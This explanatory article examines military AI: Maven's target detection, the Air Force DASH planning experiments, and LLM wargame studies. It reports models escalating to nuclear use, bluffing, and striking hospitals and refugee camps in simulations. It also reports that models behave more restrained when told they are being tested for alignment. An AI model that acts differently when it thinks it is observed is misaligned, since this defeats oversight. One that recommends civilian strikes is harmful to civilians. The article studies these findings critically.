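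Those figures describe software that developers have since retrained and partly replaced. No newer official figure seems to be public, so nobody outside the programme can say whether today's Maven beats an analyst. The earlier models did worse when scenes differed from their training images, and the current ones probably do too. Manson reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. Snow in Ukraine also caused trouble, as did Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Developers can fix such weaknesses once someone notices them. Soldiers in Scarlet Dragon saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. An enemy can also create new weaknesses on purpose. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones in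 Ukraine, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets there because the rest are camouflaged. He wants more autonomy in drones, so he has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

### What a single alarm is worth

A commander needs to know how often an alarm turns out to be a real target, which a figure such as "60 per cent accurate" leaves out. This rate depends on how rare targets are as well as on the detector.

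The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system. A detector scans 10,000 objects, of which 1 per cent, or 100, are true targets. Its sensitivity is 90 per cent, meaning that it raises an alarm for 90 of the 100. Its specificity is 95 per cent, meaning that it correctly ignores 95 per cent of the 9,900 harmless objects. The remaining 5 per cent, or 495 objects, set off false alarms. Of the 585 alarms in total, only 90 are correct, which is about 15 per cent. In general, if $p$ is the share of objects that are targets, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, then

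$$P(\text{target} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

A developer could truthfully advertise that this detector classifies 95 per cent of all objects correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99 per cent correctly.

If an officer points the same detector at an armoured column in open desert, where perhaps 20 per cent of objects are targets, 82 per cent of its alarms are correct. Over a city, where the share might be far below 1 per cent, almost all its alarms are false, even though the software is the same.

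A second sensor helps if it makes different mistakes. Requiring alarms from two independent detectors of this quality raises the share of correct alarms from 15 to about 77 per cent, though the pair detects only 81 of the 100 targets. If the same object sets off a false alarm in both, such as a greenhouse frame that looks like a launcher on any camera, the second alarm adds no information. Human reviewers can also remove false alarms, but at 72 seconds per alarm, one person would need almost twelve hours to check all 585.

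### Language models in Maven

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks, and Claude later powered Maven's language features. Palantir's documents describe tools for asking questions about uploaded files, building assistants that use a unit's own information, and creating new functions without writing code. A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, suggest courses of action, and find patterns across thousands of earlier detections. Military Times reports that Claude also ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

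Language models can use context that an object detector cannot represent, such as the sentence "the depot moved in March, according to one source of unknown reliability". A language model can find that sentence in a long file and show it to an analyst, but it may also shorten it to "the depot moved in March", leaving out the caveat about the source.

The reported gains are mostly in speed. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. She also said that the ability to check the results was quietly eroding. CSIS is more optimistic, writing that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about time and staff numbers. Error rates from before and after Maven had language models would help show whether quality has suffered, but none appear to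 be public.

Outside tests are also out of date. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, questioned Microsoft's Copilot assistant when it ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a model that is now several generations old. It summarised a handbook and a mission report well, but when they repeated a conversation on another day, it gave different suggestions for no apparent reason. They also report that it "admitted" to having trouble with complex scenarios, but this is weak evidence because a language model's answers often agree with a questioner who presses it.

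Even the model inside Maven has changed. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which also concerned domestic mass surveillance, led President Trump in February 2026 to order federal agencies to stop using its products. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported in March that many of Maven's prompts and workflows relied on Claude and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that by October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, was saying Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. He may be right, but he was describing his own company's product. Two language models can rank the same list of targets differently, so the Pentagon needs to repeat any tests it ran with the old model on the new one.

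### Search, learning and language

Finding a target still leaves the commander to decide what to do about it, and software can propose that as well. For each candidate plan, a planning program has to estimate what would happen and how good that would be. In mathematical form, it looks for the plan $a$ with the highest expected value:

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $o$ is a possible outcome, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of that outcome if the force carries out plan $a$, and $U(o)$ is the outcome's value. The approaches to planning differ in where these two quantities come from.

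A search program works through possible plans and scores them. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten aircraft to ten targets, one each, which a computer can check easily. Adding routes, timing and refuelling creates far too many combinations to check, so the program drops unpromising partial plans early. Programmers write both the model that predicts what a plan will lead to and the formula that scores it, and the program doesn't account for anything they leave out.

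With reinforcement learning, a program plays a simulated battle many thousands of times and receives a reward after each attempt. It gradually shifts towards actions that led to higher rewards. This can produce tactics that no programmer thought of, but the program can also learn to exploit errors in the simulation. For example, if a bug makes fuel trucks indestructible, the program may learn to hide tanks behind them.

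A language model writes a plan in words, drawing on patterns in its training text and on the orders and doctrine the user includes in the prompt. It needs no special training for each battle, and it can take account of a commander's intent even if nobody has turned that intent into a formula. It may also write a plan that reads well but can't be carried out, for example because the aircraft would run out of fuel.

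COA-GPT is an early example ("COA" stands for "course of action"). Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory introduced it in 2024. The user supplies a mission description as text and images, and the prompt adds military doctrine. The model drafts a course of action within seconds and revises it when the commander comments. Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a militarised version of the computer game StarCraft II and reported better results than those of reinforcement-learning programs. The experiment showed that a general model could write an executable plan without first being trained on the scenario. But the enemy and the scoring were those of a game. Gallitelli, who uses COA-GPT as his case study, argues for treating such systems as tools for a planner who makes the final decision.

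### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared software with trained staff in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Each experiment isolates one part of a battle manager's work. The Air Force claimed that tools in the first experiment, held in the summer of 2025, made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

In the DASH-2 experiment in July 2025, six companies and one military team had two weeks to write software that matched weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Official accounts of the solutions' quality differ. The Department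 of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance", but mentions a case where a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the machine plans would not work. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, so an expert would have to read each plan closely to catch them, which nobody could do for 6,000 plans in an hour.

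Estimates of the speed-up differ. Breaking Defense calculated from the general's figures that the software was 400 times as fast per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave a figure of 16 times, and Collins (2026) repeats it in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*. The two figures presumably measure different things.

DASH-3, held in September 2025, required more complete plans. The tasks included planning an airstrike, redirecting aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled ship adrift at sea. American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and evaluators judged 48 per cent of them viable and tactically valid. The best software tool took less than a minute and scored 97 per cent. These figures come from the Air Force's own account, Henley's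 *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

The Air Force also judged the plans. In its account, it names no outside judges, gives no scoring criteria, and does not say how many plans the percentages cover or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. It also compares the best of several tools with the people's typical performance. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the machine plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her something to build on. Her description seems to fit an ordinary tool better than the winning one.

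Ohlund acknowledged other limits in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people problems outside their training, under time pressure. One participant was a junior airman with two years' training and no background in electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, from the commander's intent to tables of missile performance, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned and reformatted all of that data beforehand. The simulation did not fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand.

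The result is still impressive. In real crises, tired people also face unfamiliar problems and too many documents, and software that does not lose track of details in them would be useful. But the expertise that Klein described depends on recognising a situation, and the experiment removed most of what these people would have recognised. Giving the human team the same cleaned data would have made the comparison fairer.

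Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching an executable plan. If a program performed each step correctly 97 per cent of the time, the errors were independent and nobody caught any of them, all 13 steps would be correct only about 67 per cent of the time. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. After a later event in May 2026 that combined several companies' tools, he told DefenseScoop that early data again showed faster decisions but that analysis was continuing. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a more recent sprint with a joint Air Force and Space Force crew but gives no viability rates.

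### Prediction and judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay offer a way to tell which of these tasks suit machines. Their 2022 article in *International Security*, "Prediction and Judgment", treats AI as a technology that makes prediction easier. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape is a tank or where a missile will land. Judgement means deciding what outcomes are worth. In the formula for choosing a plan, $P$ comes from prediction and $U$ from judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that as prediction gets easier, good data and sound judgement become more valuable, because a prediction is of little use without them.

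Automation therefore works best where the data are good and people agree on the value of the outcomes. Scheduling engine maintenance is a plausible case, because sensors record how engines wear and everyone wants the aircraft to be fit to fly. Where the data are good but people disagree about values, Goldfarb and Lindsay recommend that people and machines work together. For example, satellite images may show exactly where a power station is, but officers may disagree about whether cutting off a city's electricity is worth it. People should make the decisions for which both good data and agreement are lacking, such as whether to start a war.

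They call the remaining combination premature automation. The goal seems clear, so a commander is tempted to hand the task to a machine, which will get it wrong because the data are poor. Killing enemy fighters and sparing civilians is a clear goal, but in a city where fighters wear ordinary clothes, the data may not separate the two groups. Similarly, the detector in the earlier example raised 495 false alarms even though there was no disagreement about what counted as a target.

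Their scheme is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. A commander may not know the data are bad until something goes wrong, and an enemy can quickly make good data unreliable by changing uniforms or broadcasting false signals. People may also believe they agree on values until they have to assign a numerical value to a neighbour's neutrality when making a plan.

*AI for Military Decision-Making*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives more practical guidance. It asks commanders to examine a system's scope, its data and how people use it. On scope, it warns that systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training, and that people are more likely to misuse a flexible tool if it has no defined purpose. On data, it notes that combat records are scarce, and that sensor placement, deception and social media skew them. On human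 use, it warns that language models can state errors confidently and invent justifications, and that organisations may cut staff or hurry decisions because a system seems easy to operate.

CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. In the strait, software can estimate where the silent aircraft will be in sixty seconds from its speed and heading, and engineers can check these estimates against thousands of recorded flights. Whether the pilot will turn away after a warning depends on his orders, his nerves and what he thinks the ship is about to do. There are no accurate models of that and very little direct data. CSET considers some of this uncertainty irreducible, so a system that gives a precise probability for the enemy's next move may overstate how much anyone can know.

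Most of the published DASH criteria concern physical factors. Ohlund lists risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. A plan can satisfy all of them and still provoke the retaliation the commander most wanted to avoid.

### Why success in games carries over only partly

Programs have beaten the best human players at chess and Go, which can make war look like a harder game of the same kind. Gallitelli cites Tolstoy's objection that a chess player can see the whole board while a general cannot. That particular objection is much weaker now. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, in which players see only part of the map. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game in which people negotiate and make and break alliances.

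Those games still had fixed rules and a score. AlphaStar could play far more matches than any person has time for because the game software computed the result of every move and determined the winner. In war each side looks for moves the other has not thought of, and a simulation written beforehand will not contain them. Simulations also leave out much of what makes command difficult, so a program trained in one practises with less confusion than it would face in a real war. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said in November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate" into wargames, even on the American side (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

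The missing score is harder to replace. Captured territory meant little in the Vietnam War, so Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated their counts to please their superiors, and the count did not measure the enemy's determination. Gallitelli cites a later survey in which only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the measure effective. A learning program rewarded for body count would also push the number up, and it would have no way to detect that the war was going badly.

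Recent general-purpose models weaken the argument from games, because nobody has to give them the rules of a war or a reward for winning it. They learn from large amounts of text, including campaign histories, doctrine, memoirs and diplomatic records. They can process an order written in ordinary language, list moves its author did not consider, and prompt the commander to define success. The best DASH-3 tool handled unfamiliar problems using a 20-page briefing. Niewood hopes that AI could supply some of the fog of war missing from wargames by playing commanders and operators with realistic personalities. Human officers also have less experience than the argument assumes. Few have fought a major war, and almost none has commanded in several. They too learn strategy from books and exercises, and a model has been trained on more of those books than an officer has read.

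This reply rebuts the claim that machines can handle only problems with fixed rules, but it is weaker evidence that their advice is good. Developers have made some of their clearest recent gains by training models on mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer and reward the correct ones. Nobody can check a campaign plan that way before the campaign, whether a model or an officer wrote it. The useful test would therefore be to have models and experienced staff plan the same unfamiliar campaign from the same files, and have judges score the plans without knowing who wrote which. Well-known historical campaigns would be unsuitable because the models' training data probably includes how they ended.

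## Whether language models weigh strategic consequences

Researchers can test what a language model's recommendations respond to, even though nobody can check a campaign plan before the campaign. A system takes context into account if its choices change when relevant facts change and stay the same when only the wording changes. Suppose the officer on the warship asks a model what to do about the silent aircraft. The recommendation should change if the officer adds that the coastal state signed a ceasefire an hour ago, but not if the officer lists "fire" before "wait" or repeats the question a minute later.

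A system could pass this test and still give terrible advice. For example, a system that always recommended firing on airliners and never on bombers would respond reliably to the facts. But the test works even where experts disagree about the right answer, as they usually do in a crisis. Its main difficulty is that some changes are hard to classify. Adding a deadline, for example, can change the facts of a crisis, but it can also make the same crisis sound more urgent.

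### Early wargames

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of invented countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the design, which later studies have reused. Each simulation had eight countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 simulated days. Every day each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a language model summarised the results for the next day. All five models escalated, even from a neutral starting point, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when they would. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human ratings of its answers.

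Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a US–China crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, altered what models decided. Those early systems therefore failed the wording part of the test, but they are several generations old.

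### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a much more detailed experiment at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other had 347 warheads but far more soldiers.

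The games lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved simultaneously. Each model chose its actions from a ladder of 30 options adapted from the work of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The ladder runs from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to tactical nuclear strikes on military targets, and finally to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne numbered the options from −95 to 1,000 for scoring but showed the models only the descriptions. Because he recorded signals and actions separately, he could measure bluffing, such as announcing an exercise and then launching an invasion.

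The models played with some skill. At low levels of the escalation ladder, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, which gave opponents reason to believe those signals. At higher levels, where the options were nuclear, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Its predictions of opponents' actions were off by an average of 85 points on the ladder, compared with 149 for Gemini. The models also described each other's habits accurately.

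But the models' choices did not always match their written analysis, even when the analysis was good. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, then predicted another empty threat and lost. In another, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened to destroy the enemy's cities on the same turn.

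Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. These figures may slightly overstate actual strikes, because they also count all higher rungs of the escalation ladder, two of which are threats against cities. The opponent de-escalated in only a quarter of the 268 cases where Payne could observe the response to a nuclear-level action.

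Even when losing, no model chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of actions. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may make giving in harder to learn than escalating, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

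The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The briefings also included warnings that backing down would drive away allies or invite further challenges. A player who took those instructions seriously had little reason to concede. In a real crisis, a leader can gain something in return for a concession, as when John F. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey to help end the Cuban missile crisis. Payne's scoring could not reward that kind of bargain.

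### Deadlines and accidents

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, the median of GPT-5.2's highest rung in each game was 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward without firing them, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, the median rose to 900, between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning before doing so, and GPT-5.2 won six games out of eight. Claude's median stayed around 850 in both conditions.

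Payne concludes that a model can look restrained in one setting and be dangerous in another, so safety tests should vary the time pressure. That is sound advice, but the deadlines were real rules of the game, which weakens the jump from 175 to 900 as evidence of sensitivity to wording. Whoever held more territory on the last turn won, so a player who was behind on turn 14 of 15 had nothing to lose within the game, and a desperate gamble was a reasonable response to the change in rules.

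Payne also acknowledges that he cannot separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them. In one deadline scenario, the leader was told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear first strike, and in another, that defeat would end the regime.

One game suggests that the scenario's story mattered as well as the incentive. GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario without a deadline, and the game ran to its 40-turn limit, which both sides knew. One side lost ground throughout, yet neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Near turn 40, the losing side had much the same reason to gamble as a player facing a 15-turn deadline, but it did not gamble. This was only one game, and the opponent was unusually passive.

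GPT-5.2 also launched two all-out nuclear strikes that it had not chosen. To simulate miscommunication and unauthorised action, Payne's program gave every nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. An accident raised the action by one to three rungs, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. In one game GPT-5.2 chose the final warning, one rung below all-out war. In the other it chose a campaign of tactical strikes, three rungs below, and described them as "strictly limited to military targets". Accidents turned both into attacks on population centres. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once, but some of Payne's footnotes wrongly describe GPT-5.2 as choosing it.

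The accidents mean that GPT-5.2 did not decide to destroy a country, but its play was still unsafe. Accidents also happen in real crises, and a leader who stops one step short of catastrophe leaves almost no room for them.

### When the facts change

A long game changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them a model is responding to. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, used short questions to isolate the effect of each factor. He asked 20 models from 13 developers to imagine leading a country and to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a full-scale war to change another government's policy. The prompt gave five forecasts, each either low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times.

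The models' answers clearly depended on all five facts, and on average they changed in the expected direction. A higher probability of success and more public support raised the models' willingness to fight, and higher costs lowered it. The probability of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models, and civilian victims had the largest effect for the other three. Many people would object to those priorities.

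Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, varied which state was making the decision. They wrote 151 nuclear policy scenarios that left out present-day alliances, so that they could put different states in the same situation. In 76 of them, a model had to recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Across eight models, the models recommended the nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when the acting state was North Korea, 20 per cent when it was Pakistan and 10 per cent when it was the United States.

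Those differences could come from prejudice in the training data or from accurate knowledge. Pakistan, for example, does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The researchers read a smaller set of answers closely, and a quarter of those written for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues decline to call the differences bias, because that would require knowing how much the acting state should matter. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary, an earlier benchmark by Jensen and others found that models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. It used different models and covered more than nuclear decisions, so the results may not conflict, but a finding about one kind of decision may not hold for another. In the newer benchmark, Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it refused arms-control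 agreements more often than most.

The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of escalation answers, and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. The rate of nuclear use looks very different from Payne's results, partly because Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, giving players repeated chances to use the weapons. A player who used them on a random 2 per cent of turns would do so at least once in 28 per cent of games that long. The rest of the difference may come from opponents who escalate and rules that reward escalation, which are absent from a single question.

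In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted Rivera's design to test whether models distinguish military from civilian targets. He ran 90 simulations of an air war among six countries, using GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. The 30 possible actions included strikes on five civilian targets, among them a refugee camp and a hospital. LLaMA struck at least one of these targets in two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in a sixth.

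Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' actions. The countries in a simulation could take up to 252 actions in total, and LLaMA averaged 3.5 civilian strikes. But the label "refugee camp" should be enough to rule out a target, so even one strike means the model failed to respond to a plain fact. Drinkall set the same war in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, and found that the location had no reliable effect on the number of civilian strikes.

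The models also tolerated more harm as the wars went on. Drinkall assigned an expected number of deaths to each civilian target and each target with both civilian and military uses, such as a bridge or a power station. The average number of expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A hospital does not become a military target because a war is getting worse, though the worsening is relevant context. The death figures are rough, since each is the average of three past attacks. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and Drinkall had no human players to compare with the models.

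### When only the wording changes

Chupilkin repeated his whole experiment, 12,800 judgements in all, with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added to the start of the prompt. The sentence contains no information about the war. The models' average willingness to start the war fell from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100. The score fell for every model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 26.8 to nearly zero.

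The extra sentence telling the models of a test also changed which facts mattered most. Civilian victims became the largest factor for 12 models, up from three, while the probability of success remained the largest for eight. Civilians moved up the ranking mainly because the other considerations had less influence. Since most scores had dropped towards zero, Chupilkin compared the two conditions by measuring each effect against the spread of a model's own scores. On this measure, the effect of success fell from 1.14 to 0.79 standard deviations, and that of public support from 0.60 to 0.30. Military deaths and economic cost lost more than half their influence. The effect of civilian victims went from 0.81 to 0.88, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

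This is the clearest failure of the test in any of these experiments. It is also a practical problem for any armed force that buys a model, since the model may show restraint when an official checks for it but not in use. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were being deceptive, and people also tend to give more respectable answers when they know they are being assessed. He tried only one very blunt sentence, and few real evaluations are so openly identified as such. However, he cites earlier research showing that models can detect when a prompt resembles an evaluation.

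Language models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and shuffled the order of the options, collecting about 380,000 answers. Models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, with rates from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some of its answers and a non-nuclear option in others.

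An option's position in the list had only a small effect, so most of this variation probably comes from the randomness with which models generate text. A setting called temperature controls that randomness, and the researchers set it fairly high. A lower temperature would make the answers more alike, but it could also hide how close a decision was. An officer who asks only once will see a single confident recommendation at either setting. Consistent answers are also not necessarily restrained, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers in these scenarios and recommended nuclear use most often.

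Jensen and colleagues also tried to increase the pressure by adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the strike was strategic, the share of nuclear recommendations rose by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no reliable change. It is hard to judge which models responded better, because the researchers always added the two statements together. A threat to a nation's survival is a relevant fact, but mentioning a nuclear strike only repeats an option already on the list. If the models treated survival as the important part, the five that barely reacted may have failed to give it enough weight.

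Elbaum and Panter, both of the Council on Foreign Relations, think users can exploit this sensitivity. They reran the neutral version of Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tried to make the model less aggressive. Lowering the temperature almost to zero reduced the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Instructing each country to write private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted reduced the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. A similar instruction to think about balancing objectives against risk reduced the score by 28 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature.

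Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that instructions can greatly change a model's behaviour. Adding about 50 words of research findings on escalation, such as that adversaries may misread military moves, reduced the score by only 8 per cent. The model responded strongly to a request to think about de-escalation but hardly at all to information about how escalation happens. A system that weighed consequences well should have made more use of that information.

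Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so a country that accepted an invasion without protest would have scored very well. If fewer than 50 words can more than halve a model's escalation score, an aggressive officer could presumably also find 50 words that raise it.

### Comparisons with people

Payne had no human control group, so it is hard to say whether the models' behaviour was unusual, because nobody knows how often people would have resorted to nuclear weapons under his rules. Drinkall cites the wargaming scholar Emery's hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted games make players more likely to escalate, including by using nuclear weapons, because they hide the moral consequences of war. If so, the game format, rather than the models, may explain some of what Payne observed.

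Payne instead compares his results with history. No leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many scholars attribute this to a taboo against nuclear use. He suggests that the taboo may depend partly on fear, which models do not feel. He also points out that 80 years is a short record and that we can only study crises that ended without nuclear war. The taboo may have held only because no crisis has put enough pressure on it.

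*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students who had taken part in four exercises run by American universities, three on international crises and one on a wildfire. The models received the same briefings and options as the students. Each group of students played one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action in each round. In the first round, models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, which only the three international exercises had, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent.

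The second-round figures are very low. Each question had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would match the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. By then, the models' choices were almost useless for predicting the students' choices. This does not show that the models chose badly, because the students were not commanders and a second group of students might also have disagreed with the first. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

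The models mostly gave cooperative reasons that stressed stability, coordination and reducing risk. Yet the six models included GPT-5.2 and close relatives of the Claude and Gemini models that threatened cities in Payne's games. The difference probably comes more from the exercises than from any change in the models. Solopova and colleagues offered the models economic, security and political actions, from summits to sanctions, and they describe no rule that rewarded a country for escalating one step further than its rival. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to classify the reasons, though people checked a sample.

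### Models as referees

A wargame also needs a way to determine what each move achieves. Payne used fixed formulas for this, but Rivera and Drinkall had a language model write the account of each day's events that every country then responded to, so a model influenced the consequences as well as the choices.

Military wargamers have argued for two centuries about whether umpires should follow fixed rules or use their own judgement. Prussian officers in the 1820s used tables and dice to decide whether a cannon stopped a line of infantry. By the 1870s many umpires preferred their own judgement because the rules were too slow. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested how much this choice matters when the umpire is an AI, using 378 actions from nine games of a non-military exercise with scripted players. For each action, the umpire set the minimum roll of a 20-sided die needed for success.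 Epstein kept the die rolls the same throughout, so only the umpire could change the result.

The amount of freedom the AI umpire had seems to have mattered more than which model was used. When the umpire could only adjust a number from the rulebook, running it again changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes, compared with 14 to 16 per cent when it set the number freely. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro added only about 3 percentage points, and Epstein cautions that nine games are too few to confirm even that difference.

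Overall success rates can conceal these changes. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only eight because the reversals mostly cancelled out. In a military game, such a reversal could determine whether a blockade held. Epstein's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and he measured how stable the rulings were, not whether they were correct. Still, a staff that runs an AI-refereed wargame once and plans around the result could be relying on a ruling that would have been different on a second run.

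### From simulated leaders to real advisers

The experiments suggest that language models reason well about opponents. They use reputation, bluff and deterrence without detailed instruction, forecast moves with fair accuracy and respond sensibly to the odds of success. But their choices depend too much on framing, and a sentence about testing or a second run can change the recommendation. Analysing an opponent well and choosing consistently are separate abilities, so the models are better suited to suggesting what an enemy might do, where staff can discard bad ideas, than to telling a commander what to do next.

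It is uncertain how far either reading applies to systems in service. The researchers tested general models, mostly in their standard form, while a military system has its own instructions, documents and tools, and sometimes additional training. Jensen and colleagues say that systems set up this way may behave differently and need their own tests. The models also change quickly. Later in 2026, Chupilkin used newer models from all three developers whose models played Payne's games.

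Fixed lists of options are another limitation. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their escalation questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time. Across all the subjects the study covered, the models' alternatives usually combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Good human advisers often answer that way too, or ask for more information first.

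The experiments are even weaker evidence about real leaders, who can delay, consult allies or send a private message to the other side. Most of these studies give the model the leader's role, but few governments plan to do that. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model is much more likely to draft options for officials, who may be tired when they read them, and none of these experiments had a person decide whether to follow a model's recommendation.

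## How people respond to machine advice

Advice can help or harm a decision only if the officer accepts it. On the warship, the software may label the silent aircraft correctly or incorrectly, and the officer may accept or reject the label. The officer can also make a mistake when the software displays nothing.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias covers two errors. An officer makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, such as firing because the software has labelled an airliner as a fighter. An error of omission is missing something because the software did not flag it. For example, an officer may not look for a small, low-flying drone if it never appears on the threat list.

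The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice. False alarms often cause it, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security that reviews research on how people use automation. A crew using the illustrative detector described earlier, whose alarms were wrong 85 per cent of the time, would soon learn to ignore it and would then miss real targets too. Aversion can also harm planning. If the DASH-3 results from Nellis Air Force Base held in a real headquarters, a planner who distrusted the best tool would often replace a workable plan with an unworkable one.

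*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) counts the shooting down of Iran Air 655 as a case of aversion, because the Vincennes crew substituted their own judgement for correct information from Aegis. The example fits only partly, because some of the crew seem to have misread or misremembered the numbers, or never looked them up, which is different from considering a recommendation and rejecting it.

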